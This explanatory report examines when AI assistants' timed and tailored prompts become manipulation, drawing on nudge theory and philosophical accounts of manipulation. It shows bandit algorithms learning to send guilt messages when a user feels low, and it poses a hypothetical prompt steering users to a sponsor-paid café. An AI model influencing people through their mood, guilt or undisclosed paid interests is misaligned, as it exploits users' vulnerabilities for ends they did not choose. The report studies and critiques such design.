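# Timed and tailored prompts from AI assistants: where a nudge becomes manipulation

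## What a nudge is, and how AI assistants came to send them

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters what people do, without removing any options or significantly changing their cost. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word this meaning in 2008, and for years the usual examples were pension forms, cafeteria counters and text messages from a doctor. AI assistants now send nudges too. Several message their users unasked, and this kind of software can choose when to send a message and how to word it, based on what it has stored about the recipient.

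In this report, a prompt is a message in which an assistant suggests an action to a person, not the text a person types into an AI model. Timing means using data about the person's situation or state to choose when to send a prompt. Tailoring means using data about the person's traits or past responses to choose its content or wording. A well-timed prompt can get someone to take the walk they meant to take, but a prompt can also reach people when they are tired or sad and push them towards something that mainly benefits somebody else. Writers on the ethics of nudging have long argued about where acceptable influence ends and manipulation begins, mostly using cafeterias and pension plans as examples.

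### The cafeteria, the pension and the pill

*Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) opens with Carolyn, an invented director of school catering. She discovers that she can raise or lower the amount children eat of many foods by as much as 25 percent by rearranging the dishes, without changing the menus. The figure is part of the story, not a research finding. Her friends variously suggest that she arrange the food to leave the children best off, place it at random, copy what the children would pick on their own, maximise profit, or favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes. Copying the children's own picks is difficult because what they pick depends on the order of the dishes. Thaler and Sunstein think she should choose the arrangement that leaves the children best off.

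Carolyn is a choice architect, their name for anyone who decides how to present a choice to someone else. Doctors who describe treatments to patients and designers of ballot papers are choice architects. A salesperson is one too, so the term doesn't imply good intentions.

A nudge has to leave every option available, keep people's economic incentives roughly as they were, and be "easy and cheap to avoid", so much of what a choice architect can do is not a nudge. Putting fruit at eye level meets these conditions, but banning junk food does not. Thaler and Sunstein also explain the idea through an imaginary species, the Econs, who are the perfectly rational agents of economics textbooks. A tax on sweets would change what Econs buy, whereas a nudge affects real people but not Econs. This comparison explains much of the later argument. Econs never forget anything or put anything off, so if a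 nudge works only on people who do, a critic can ask whether it compensates for those weaknesses or exploits them.

Pension enrolment is the best-known case. Harvard Law School's *Intelligent design*, an article about the book, points out that many people never join an employer's retirement plan even when it comes with a heavy subsidy. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes Edna, a professor who likes her university's plan but hasn't got around to signing up. The university then changes the default, meaning the outcome a person gets by doing nothing, so that Edna is enrolled unless she opts out. She still does nothing, and is very glad of the result. Thaler and Sunstein attribute the strength of defaults to "status quo bias", the tendency to stay with whatever is already in place.

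In Sunstein's health example, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets. His doctor occasionally texts him, and Luke takes the pills and is glad to get the texts.

Both cases fit the definition, but they work differently. Edna's default takes effect if she does nothing. Luke's text has no effect until he reads it and gets up, so he knows that someone wants something of him and can decide whether to go along. A prompt from an assistant resembles Luke's text in this respect. Thaler and Sunstein recommend reminders because everybody forgets things. They once met three senior administrators of the University of Chicago on the last day staff could change their benefits. One was planning to do it later and was glad of the reminder, another had forgotten, and the third hoped his wife had remembered.

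### Libertarian paternalism and its standard

Thaler and Sunstein call their case for nudging libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because they want people to stay free to go their own way, and to be able to do so easily. It is paternalist because they think employers, governments and others may legitimately try to steer people towards longer, healthier and better lives. They argue that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information and complete self-control.

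Another argument is that steering people is unavoidable. Thaler (2008) said in *Master Class 2008*, "It's impossible not to meddle." Sunstein and Thaler (2003) had reasoned in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* that people's preferences are often ill-formed, so defaults, framing and starting points will influence their choices whatever anyone intends.

This argument is persuasive for cafeterias and pension plans. The food has to go somewhere, and an employer has to decide what happens to staff who never return the form. It is less persuasive for reminders, because Luke's doctor could choose not to text him, and an assistant could also send nothing. An assistant faces Carolyn's problem only when it is going to send a message anyway, because the message must have some wording and arrive at some hour.

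If steering people is legitimate, there must still be a limit on where they may be steered. Thaler and Sunstein's limit is that a nudge should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves", not merely in the opinion of whoever designs the choice. Sunstein compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which picks a route to the destination the driver has entered. This is still paternalism, because it assumes the driver would pick a worse route alone, but it is paternalism only about means, because the driver chooses the destination.

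The phrase does not specify when people make the judgment. For Luke and Edna the timing makes no difference, because they wanted the outcome beforehand and approve of it afterwards. Sunstein thinks the same holds for people who struggle with self-control, such as Joan, a student who would like to drink less but finds it difficult. The economist Robert Sugden agreed about such cases but doubted that many people would admit to having this problem. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and 70 percent said they had some issue of self-control. Sunstein calls this a preliminary test, and it is also a weak one, because the question began by telling people that many others believe they have the same problem.

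The difficult cases are those in which the nudge produces the preference. Suppose Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with thin coverage, and she likes it and has no wish to switch. Had she been enrolled in an expensive plan with broad coverage, she would have liked that too and not wanted to switch. Since she would approve of either plan afterwards, her judgement gives the choice architect no basis for choosing between them. Sugden objects more fundamentally that saying what Mary "really" prefers means imagining a rational agent with stable preferences inside an error-prone shell. He finds no good psychological basis for that picture, and without it, nudging is plain paternalism. Sunstein replies that he and Thaler never denied the paternalism. They wanted a standard to constrain it, and theirs still rules out some nudges: if Mary had hated her plan, the nudge would have failed.

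That answer works for health plans. It is less reassuring when the choice architect is good at changing what people want. Sunstein admits he is uneasy about this, citing the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother. If someone can reshape people's preferences, those people will be content with almost any outcome. What a person asked for before any nudge is therefore better evidence of what they want than their satisfaction after months of nudging.

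### Assistants that write first

A proactive AI assistant starts messages or tasks without being asked. OpenAI took a step towards one in September 2025 with Pulse, a ChatGPT feature. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), Pulse went through a user's chat history, stored memories and feedback each night and delivered a set of short updates the next day, such as next steps for someone training for a triathlon. Users could connect their email and calendar, and could influence later updates by giving a thumbs up or down. Pulse delivered updates only once a day, but OpenAI was already exploring how to bring people things "at the right moments throughout the day". Some of the stored memories came from a background process OpenAI had introduced that April, which uses past conversations to keep ChatGPT's picture of a user up to date. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you*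 (2025) cautioned that not everyone would want a chatbot that works this way.

A year later, on 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, assistants that keep working in the background after the user has closed the chat. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that every dot runs on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and that users can link it to over 4,000 apps. Meta had launched Muse, a rival meant to do similar work, a few weeks before. Among individual subscribers, only those on the Pro plan could use dots at first. OpenAI extended them to the Plus plan worldwide on 2 December 2026.

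OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, promises that dots "learn what matters to you" and "find ways to help before you ask". A dot might notice an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and look for a better deal. It might find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request. This is a company describing its own product, but Ortiz (2026), a reporter who had long been sceptical of AI agents, describes a similar experience in *Dots opens up*. Ortiz set up a dot on a whim and, without typing anything else, received notifications about things it had flagged, which Ortiz found amazing.

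One of the launch demonstrations comes close to the kind of prompt this report examines. In Keverenge's account, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries, with prices. The user picks one, and the dot waits for approval before it places the order. The user controls the purchase, but the suggestion arrives when they are probably hungry and narrows the nearby delivery options to two meals. OpenAI also lets users set rules that block particular actions or require approval for them. These controls govern what a dot does, but a prompt affects the user earlier, when they read it.

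Companies have their own reasons to want assistants that write first. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler (2026) sees unrequested messages as the main advance on older assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Siegler argues that people who can ask for anything often cannot think what to ask for, and that these messages both get them started and keep them coming back. Siegler also warns that users will turn a service off if it pesters them or its suggestions seem "creepy". So a company has good reason to find out which prompts people put up with and act on. That often serves the user too, though the prompt that keeps someone subscribed may not be the one that helps them most.

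In Thaler and Sunstein's terms, the company that runs such an assistant is a choice architect, even if software selects each message. Unlike Carolyn, who arranges the same counter for every child in the school, the company can present choices differently to each user and change the presentation the next day.

### Five versions of one prompt

Suppose a user has asked an assistant to help them walk more. The assistant has access to their calendar, their past conversations and a record of how they responded to earlier messages. It could send any of these:

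1. **The standard reminder.** At 6 pm the user gets the same message as everyone else who has set this goal: time for a walk.
2. **The calendar reminder.** The assistant checks the user's calendar and sends the message when they have a free half-hour.
3. **The learned wording.** This user has tended to go out after messages that mention an unbroken run of days, and to ignore messages about heart health. The assistant mentions the run of days.
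4. **The guilt message.** The user's messages this evening suggest that they are feeling low. The assistant picks this evening to write that they promised themselves they would do this, and that they are letting themselves down again.
5. **The café route.** The assistant suggests a pleasant route that happens to pass a café, and the café pays the assistant's maker for the visit.

The user asked for help with walking, and every version is about walking. The assistant never prevents the user from staying in or charges them for it. Luke's doctor could have sent the standard reminder with an ordinary phone. The other four depend on knowledge of the user's day, a record of what has worked on them before, a reading of their mood, or a payment they may not know about. Which of the five are nudges, which are manipulation, and what decides it?

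## What makes an influence manipulative

All five prompts, including both the plain reminder and the reproach on a bad evening, seem to fit Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge. So calling a prompt a nudge doesn't settle whether it is manipulative, and Sunstein himself accepts that some nudges are. Philosophers define manipulation in several ways, and they disagree about exactly the kind of prompt an assistant can learn to send.

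Most accounts of manipulation begin by contrasting it with persuasion and coercion. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She could argue that shoppers stay out later in summer, so working late would bring in more commission, or she could offer overtime pay. Either way she is persuading them, because they can see what she is offering and turn it down. If she threatens to fire anyone who refuses, she is coercing them, because she has left them only one acceptable option, but they still know what she is doing and why they are giving in. Manipulation seems to be neither persuasion nor coercion, and it is hard to say what it is instead.

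### Influence that people cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who write about information ethics, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator steers another person's decision without that person being aware of it, typically by exploiting a weakness in how people decide.

Susser and colleagues compare two stories about someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, friends parade the finest martinis in front of this person, who gives in. In the second, different friends who know the person worries about gaining weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to see them. The person reads the articles, unaware of the plan, and decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues consider only the second group of friends manipulative, even though they brought about the better decision. The person knew about the first group's attempt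 to influence them and could take it into account when deciding, but couldn't do the same with the second group's hidden plan.

A manipulator need not lie or do any damage. Minnesota once told its citizens that 90 percent of them pay their taxes, to encourage the rest to pay. Susser and colleagues think this true statement was plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it, because its purpose may have been hidden.

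Sunstein doubts that anyone can say how much of an influence has to be visible. He asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people depend on reliable assumptions, which hidden influences undermine. A smoker can easily guess that the health authorities want people to stop and are appealing to fear and disgust. But suppose the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead. Smokers who found out would rightly feel manipulated. The café route from the walking example looks similar, since the user will assume that the assistant chose the route for the walk.

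Manipulation that the target can see is harder for the account to explain. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, retells a story by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and repeatedly says that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice feels very guilty and cancels. She may fully understand what he is doing, but most people would still call it manipulative. Susser and colleagues disagree. They would say that her father coerced her if she couldn't resist the guilt, and that she knowingly acted on a bad reason if she could.

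That is hard to accept, because it would mean that the guilt message is manipulative only in its choice of evening, which the user can't see, and not in its use of guilt, which they can. Klenk adds an objection that doesn't depend on intuitions about Janice. In the example, a car salesman plays on a customer's pride, and the customer sees through it. If manipulation has to be hidden, the salesman hasn't manipulated anyone, though he did what he would have done to a more gullible customer. Klenk thinks the definition should depend on what the salesman does. Otherwise the natural remedy for manipulation would be to train its targets to be more alert rather than to restrain the manipulators. Defenders of the hidden-influence view could reply that trying to hide the influence is enough, but Janice's father doesn't try to hide anything.

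### Influence that fails to respect reflection

Under Sunstein's account, an influence can be manipulative without being secret. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), he counted an action as manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he described manipulation as "a form of trickery that fails to treat people with respect", meaning respect for their ability to make deliberate choices.

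Sunstein told the interviewer that he had worked on his new book about manipulation for 15 years, and that if people didn't find it convincing, he would be so sad that he didn't know how he would cope, with two children and two dogs. Then he pointed out that he had just been manipulative. The appeal was completely open, and it gave the listener a motive for agreeing that had nothing to do with whether the book was any good. Sunstein's account does better here than the hidden-influence view, because it explains what Janice's father does wrong.

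It also risks covering too much. Klenk, following Barnhill (2016), objects that people often influence each other without appealing to deliberation or manipulating anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised 2026) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. One smart outfit is poor evidence of what someone is like from day to day, but it would be odd to accuse the candidate of manipulation.

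Susser and colleagues question the word "sufficiently". They argue that deciding how much reflection is enough requires a value judgment, which causes trouble in cases where manipulation is justified. Sunstein allows that hidden manipulation might be acceptable to save a kidnapping victim. But if the rescuers were right to trick the kidnapper, they presumably engaged his powers of reflection as much as they owed him, so by Sunstein's formula they didn't manipulate him. The newer wording drops "sufficiently", but "respect" raises much the same problem.

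In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein offers two quite different definitions without claiming that they cover everything, and he doubts that any single definition will do. He wants a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation, and an approximate definition may be good enough for that. It is less helpful to a designer deciding whether to approve a borderline message.

### Faulty states of mind and neglected reasons

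Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argued that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also go wrong, when someone dwells on something that matters little to the choice at hand. The model manipulator is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who tricks Othello into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions that lead to disaster.

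Surprisingly, the ideals that count in the 1996 version are the manipulator's own. *Interpersonal Manipulation* compares this to deception, which depends on what the deceiver takes to be true. But in Barnhill's story, Janice's father sincerely believes that his daughter ought to feel extremely guilty. By his own standards he is giving her an appropriate emotion, so under this version he isn't manipulating her. Barnhill, who otherwise agrees with Noggle, prefers to judge by what is objectively in the target's interest.

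Nagging raises a different difficulty, because it can work without creating false beliefs or misplaced feelings. A teenager who nags for a new phone may wear the parents down until they buy it while still thinking they shouldn't. In 2025, Noggle proposed a broader account in which manipulating people means inducing them to make a mistake, including the mistake of acting against their own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this account will convince people that all manipulative pressure works by inducing mistakes.

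In Klenk's definition, someone acts manipulatively if they want another person to do, think or feel something, use some method to bring it about, and disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing it. He calls this careless influence. An influencer can care whether good reasons exist and still be manipulative. For example, a car salesman may be sure that a customer needs the car, but choose his pitch without considering whether it helps the customer see why.

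Klenk gives the example of a notification from the meditation app Headspace. The notification is manipulative if the designers chose it because it gets people to open the app, and would have sent it even if it didn't show users a reason to meditate, but not if they chose it because it shows users such a reason. This is true whether or not users recognize what the designers are doing.

Critics can complain that this makes nearly everyone a manipulator. Shops seldom aim to show customers what reasons they have to buy, and parents of small children often use whatever works. Klenk accepts this and says it is a problem only for people who think "manipulative" always means "wrong". He suspects that manipulation is often permissible, including the parents' kind.

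### The learned wording under each account

The learned wording, version 3 of the walking prompt, lacks the usual signs of manipulation. The streak it mentions is real, and the user asked for help with walking and can see that the message is meant to get them to walk. But the assistant mentions the streak because this user tends to go out after messages that mention it.

Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability. In their view, Uber tried to exploit people's preoccupation with goals when it told drivers who were trying to stop work, "you're $10 away from making $330!" A message about a streak appeals to the same preoccupation, but this user wants to walk, whereas Uber's drivers wanted to go home. If the streak helps the user overcome a weakness, it may not be exploiting one. Whether the influence is hidden depends on what the user assumes.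 Someone who thinks everybody gets the streak message is wrong about why it arrived, but someone who knows that the assistant tracks what works on them is not, so by this test the same message could be manipulative for only one of them.

Sunstein would probably accept the message, because it states a fact that the user can think about. This is not certain, since the assistant has stopped mentioning heart health, a topic that arguably gives the user more to reflect on. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters interview, Sunstein also warned about algorithms that can identify each person's vulnerability, but he was worried that companies would use them to manipulate people into buying things, and nobody is selling anything in version 3.

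For Noggle, the issue is whether the streak deserves the attention it gets. It is a fair reason for someone building a habit to go out tonight, but not for someone with a fever, so a message that makes a feverish person fret about the streak directs attention to the wrong thing. Under the 1996 version, the answer would also depend on what the people behind the assistant believe. They would be manipulating the user if they thought streaks were silly but effective, but not if they sent the same message believing that streaks are a good reason to walk.

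The streak message is most clearly manipulative under Klenk's definition. If the assistant chooses messages only by whether the user went out, it would have chosen this one whether or not it revealed a reason to walk, and that makes the influence careless. A company could arguably avoid this by first limiting the assistant to messages that give the user a real reason, then having it choose among those by whether the user went out after similar messages.

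A message can influence someone without bypassing their judgement, though. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudges work through heuristics, many of which are good rules of thumb that people can set aside when they see a better way to decide. Someone on a streak who thinks "I've managed eleven days, so I may as well do today" is reasoning sensibly. Parmer worries that designers can rely on people to reason well and guide themselves towards the designers' own ends. If a company likes streaks mainly because they stop people cancelling their subscriptions, the user's sensible reasoning serves the company's ends.

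Klenk's test is the most useful of the four for this prompt. The standard reminder could also have happened to mention a streak, and the two messages would then have differed only in how the assistant chose the words. But calling an influence manipulative in Klenk's sense doesn't imply blame, so the test doesn't settle whether the company should stop.

### Whether nudging as such is manipulation

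The same accounts conflict over much older nudges. Susser and colleagues think most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend are not manipulative, because they are transparent, correct people's weaknesses instead of exploiting them, and treat everyone alike. Klenk thinks at least some paternalist choice architects do manipulate people. He says these architects may care about people's reasons, but choose methods for their effectiveness and not for the insight they provide. Edna's pension default seems to fit this description, since it enrolled her without showing her any reason to save.

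In 2010, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made an influential case against nudging, which *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes at length. They distinguish freedom, the alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, the person's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge hardly affects freedom. But Hausman and Welch think it reduces autonomy when it pushes people towards an option by something other than rational persuasion, because what people do then partly reflects the choice architect's tactics.

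Hausman and Welch ask readers to suppose that subliminal messages worked and that a government flashed "Brush your teeth!" on screen during prime-time television. This might threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than punishing people for not wearing seat belts, because a driver who buckles up resentfully has still decided to do so in a way that the person brushing their teeth has not. In a passage that Gingerich (2015) quotes, Hausman and Welch conclude that nudges are on the face of it as threatening to liberty as open coercion, so far as those nudges are attempts to undermine people's control over their own deliberation.

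The qualifier "so far as" matters because few nudges resemble a subliminal message. Hausman and Welch themselves don't object to cooling-off periods, which counteract impulsiveness without pushing people towards any particular choice. Luke's text from his doctor doesn't look like an attempt to undermine his control either.

Wilkinson, who teaches politics at the University of Auckland, thinks only some nudges are manipulative, and he doesn't think you can tell which from the technique alone. His water bill in New Zealand, for example, shows how much an average family uses. Some households may cut back simply to conform. When Wilkinson saw that his own household was above the norm, he looked for a leak and fixed it. One might say that the bill manipulated the conformers, but it gave him useful evidence. He thinks the nudger's intention matters as well as the technique. An employer who enrols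 staff in a pension by default, and is happy for those with good reasons to opt out, isn't trying to control anybody.

Defenders of nudging argue that steering people is unavoidable. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) report in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that Thaler and Sunstein consider opposition to nudging a "literal non-starter" for that reason. Hausman and Welch accept that shaping a choice must be permissible when it is unavoidable, but they distinguish deliberate shaping from accidental shaping. Even if people would have chosen just as badly by themselves, they write, deliberate shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another".

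The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Jones isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable.

The example shows that people are responsible for influence they design on purpose, even when some influence was bound to occur, but not that designing it is wrong. Carolyn also takes advantage of something unavoidable when she decides where to put the fruit, but unlike Jones, she does it to benefit the people she influences. An assistant's maker can't rely heavily on the unavoidability argument, because nothing forces a company to record which wordings influence which user.

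### Manipulative, wrong and harmful

Whether an influence is manipulative, whether it is wrong and whether it does harm are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Sunstein separates the definition of manipulation from the moral judgement, and thinks a manipulative act can be good. A doctor might manipulate a patient to reduce a serious risk to the patient's health. An influence can also do harm without being manipulative, since the standard reminder could send a user out onto an icy pavement.

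Manipulation can be objectionable even when it does no harm. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. It benefits her and supports her own decision, and on balance he probably did the right thing, but an honest method would have been better. Some philosophers call such an act "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against it that other reasons can outweigh. Others think there is only a presumption against manipulation, which can disappear altogether, as it does when a footballer feints to fool a defender.

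Sunstein gives two grounds for the presumption: manipulation is an affront to people's autonomy and dignity, and it may lead them to choose what is good for the manipulator instead of what is good for them. The concern about harm counts strongly against the café route and weakly against the learned wording. The concern about autonomy and dignity applies even when the outcome is excellent, so a guilt message that gets a sad person out for a healthy walk may still be a bad way to treat them.

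Wilkinson thinks that manipulation is not even slightly wrong if the target agrees to it. He says he took eight years to join a pension scheme and would have been glad if his employer had enrolled him automatically. He also thinks that major benefits can justify a little manipulation without consent, such as painting lines on a road that make drivers feel they are going faster than they are. A user who tells an assistant to use whatever works on them has agreed to wording it has learned works on them, but a user who only asked for help with walking has agreed to some prompts and perhaps not to a record of their susceptibilities. If that user would object, the benefit of one extra walk is too small to justify the record.

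### Manipulation without intention

Wilkinson says that manipulation needs a manipulator who wants to control what someone else believes or does. Noggle's 1996 definition includes an attempt. Neither fits software that just keeps whatever works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts and selects those that increase some behaviour, such as buying a product or staying on the platform. The algorithm could end up with influences that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

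Calling this only "manipulation-like", or not manipulation at all, seems too convenient for the companies involved, and people don't require that much intention of each other. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents are a way of making them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. Manne thinks she is still manipulating them. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, argues that wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how you get them to do it is enough intention for manipulation.

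The four accounts differ in how easily they can include software. Sunstein's 2016 formula fits best, because it depends on whether a statement or action engages people's reflection, and a message can fail to do that whoever or whatever produced it. His later word, "trickery", is harder to apply without somebody to do the tricking. The hidden-influence view may or may not include software. Klenk notes that, on this view, someone can manipulate by accident as long as the influence stays hidden. But *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people covertly, which suggests that a person or company is using it. Noggle's early version is the hardest to apply to software, because a ranking algorithm has no ideals that anyone's beliefs or emotions could fall short of.

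Klenk's definition still requires an aim, but what makes the influence manipulative is a lack of concern, and software can lack concern. In 2021 he suggested that machines might be able to influence people only by manipulation. He argued that most AI systems couldn't understand causes, let alone what it is for one thing to be a reason for another. That looks dated for the language models that now write the messages, which can explain quite well why a particular person might want to go for a walk. It remains true of a simple program that ranks finished messages by how often people act on them. An assistant could contain both, with a model that writes ten sensible messages and a program that ranks them without taking their content into account.

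The most promising practical approach is to look at the people who built the system. On one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an algorithm is manipulative if its designers didn't take enough care to keep it from influencing users in manipulative ways, even if they never meant it to. This avoids having to decide what software can intend. A company that sets a system to get people to act on more prompts, and never checks how it does so, has failed to take that care.

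## How an assistant learns which prompts work on a person

A company can get people to act on more of its prompts without a theory of persuasion, by using software that learns from their responses. The software observes the person's situation, chooses whether to send a prompt and which one, records the response, and updates its estimates of what works before it chooses again. Health researchers built this loop years before OpenAI and Meta released assistants that message users first. Their version is the easiest to follow because they named its parts and published their results.

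### The loop in a health programme

Health researchers call such a programme a just-in-time adaptive intervention. According to *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*, it aims to provide the right type and amount of support at the right time by adapting to a person's changing state and surroundings. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* lists the parts of one such programme for people trying to stop smoking.

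The long-term goal, or distal outcome, is seven days in a row without smoking by week 12. Twelve weeks is too long to wait to find out whether one message helped, so the designers also chose a proximal outcome that they can measure soon after each message, which is whether the person has used a technique for managing their own behaviour in the past hour. At each decision point, which comes every two hours of the waking day, the software chooses among the intervention options: suggest an easy technique, suggest a more demanding one, or send nothing. It chooses by applying a decision rule, a set of if-then statements, to tailoring variables such as the person's self-reported stress level.

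The calendar reminder from the walking example fits this pattern. The decision points might come every half-hour from five to nine in the evening. The tailoring variable is the calendar, and the rule is to send the message if the next half-hour is free. A designer wrote that rule in advance, for a reason the user could easily understand. But even a rule like this can fail if its proximal outcome is poorly chosen. If the designers count a message as a success whenever the user opens the app, users may open the app often without walking any more than before.

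Designers also need to know which messages work, and when. An ordinary trial randomises each person once, to get the programme or not. The design in *Microrandomized trials* randomises each person at every decision point. Researchers can then estimate the effect of a single kind of message, and whether that effect changes over time.

A trial of this kind tested HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, with 44 adults over six weeks. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which reuses the data, reports 37 participants and adds some details of the design. Each participant wore a tracker and picked five times of day, about two and a half hours apart, when suggestions could arrive. At each time, the app chose at random whether to suggest a walk, suggest a break from sitting, or send nothing. It tailored the wording to the person's circumstances and sent nothing if they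 were already walking. The researchers then counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.

On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to a baseline of 253, an increase of 14 percent, or less than half a minute of walking. The increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06). Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, or 24 percent. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect, though a person can follow that advice without taking many steps.

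These averages hide a steep decline over the weeks of the trial. At the start, a suggestion of either kind added 167 steps on average, and a suggestion to walk added 271, more than doubling the count. The researchers could measure this because the app regularly sent nothing, so they could compare people's steps with and without a message. An app that only counts the walks people take after its messages will also count walks they would have taken anyway.

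### Learning while sending

HeartSteps chose at random so that researchers could study the results afterwards and write a better rule. A bandit algorithm does both at once, improving its rule after each response while it continues to send messages. It is named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines doesn't know how often each one pays out, and learns only about the one they play. Similarly, an assistant choosing between wordings learns only about the one it sends. The equivalent of the payout is the reward, the number the system is built to increase, which here is 1 if the user goes for a walk after the message and 0 if they don't.

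The gambler has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out to be better. Thompson sampling is a common way of doing this. Suppose a wording has had *s* successes and *f* failures with a particular user. The algorithm represents its uncertainty about the wording's true success rate, θ, as a beta distribution:

θ ~ Beta(*s* + 1, *f* + 1)

The density of this distribution at any value of θ is proportional to θ^*s* × (1 − θ)^*f*, so values that fit the record well get more weight. The added 1s come from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first message. From the formula for the mean in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), the estimated success rate is:

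estimate = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the procedure line by line. Applied to messages, it has three steps:

1. Draw one random value of θ from each wording's distribution.
2. Send the wording with the highest draw.
3. Add 1 to that wording's *s* if the user acts on the message, or to its *f* if not.

A wording that has done poorly in only a few trials still has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is tried again, while one that has failed many times hardly ever is. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) presents this as the method's advantage, because it explores where more information could help find the best option and avoids trials that would provide nothing useful.

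Suppose an assistant has three messages to get its user to walk. The plan reminder says the user meant to go at six, the social comparison says most people with the same goal have already been out today, and the guilt message says the user is letting themselves down again. The assistant has sent each one 20 times, and the user has acted on 4 plan reminders, 5 social comparisons and 9 guilt messages. With a uniform prior, the estimated success rates are 5/22, 6/22 and 10/22, or about 23, 27 and 45 percent.

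Under Thompson sampling, the next message has about an 87 percent chance of being a guilt message. If the user keeps responding at these rates, that chance will rise as the record grows. Nobody has programmed the software to make the user feel guilty, and the calculation would be the same if the messages were called A, B and C. This is careless influence in Klenk's sense, because the program takes no account of the user's reasons.

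The basic method also assumes that each success rate stays the same, which HeartSteps gives good reason to doubt. If a person responds to guilt for a month and then stops, the early successes remain in the count, so the assistant will keep sending guilt messages for some time.

A contextual bandit adds the person's situation. In its simplest form it keeps a separate count for every combination of wording *a* and context *x*:

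estimate(*a*, *x*) = (*s*(*a*, *x*) + 1) / (*n*(*a*, *x*) + 2)

Here *n* is the number of times the assistant has sent that wording in that context. Suppose it sent half of each set of 20 messages on evenings when the user's chats sounded low. The user acted on 7 of the 10 guilt messages on those evenings and 2 of the 10 on other evenings. For plan reminders, the count was 2 of 10 on both kinds of evening. For social comparisons, it was 2 of 10 on low evenings and 3 of 10 on other evenings. The estimate for guilt on low evenings is therefore 8/12, against 3/12 for each of the others. On other evenings, social comparison is slightly ahead, at 4/12 against 3/12 for each of the others.

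So the software will end up sending guilt messages mainly on evenings when the user feels bad. This is the fourth version of the walking prompt, and the software can learn it from a few dozen rows of data without anyone having designed it. When there are many contexts, each has too few data points for the counts to be useful, so engineers fit a statistical model that estimates the success rate from all the context variables together, but the incentive stays the same.

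### Subtracting regret

The obvious remedy is to change the reward. Suppose the assistant asks the user the next morning whether they wish it hadn't sent the message. (In bandit theory "regret" means the reward lost by not choosing the best option, but here it has its everyday meaning.) The reward becomes:

reward = acted − λ × regretted

Each term is either 1 or 0, and λ is the weight the designers give to a regretted message. Suppose the user regretted none of the plan reminders, 2 of the social comparisons and 8 of the guilt messages. The table uses a λ of 1 and regret rates estimated in the same way as the success rates.

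| Message | Acted on | Estimated success | Regretted | Estimated regret | Success minus regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan reminder | 4 of 20 | 5/22 | 0 of 20 | 1/22 | 4/22 |
| Social comparison | 5 of 20 | 6/22 | 2 of 20 | 3/22 | 3/22 |
| Guilt message | 9 of 20 | 10/22 | 8 of 20 | 9/22 | 1/22 |

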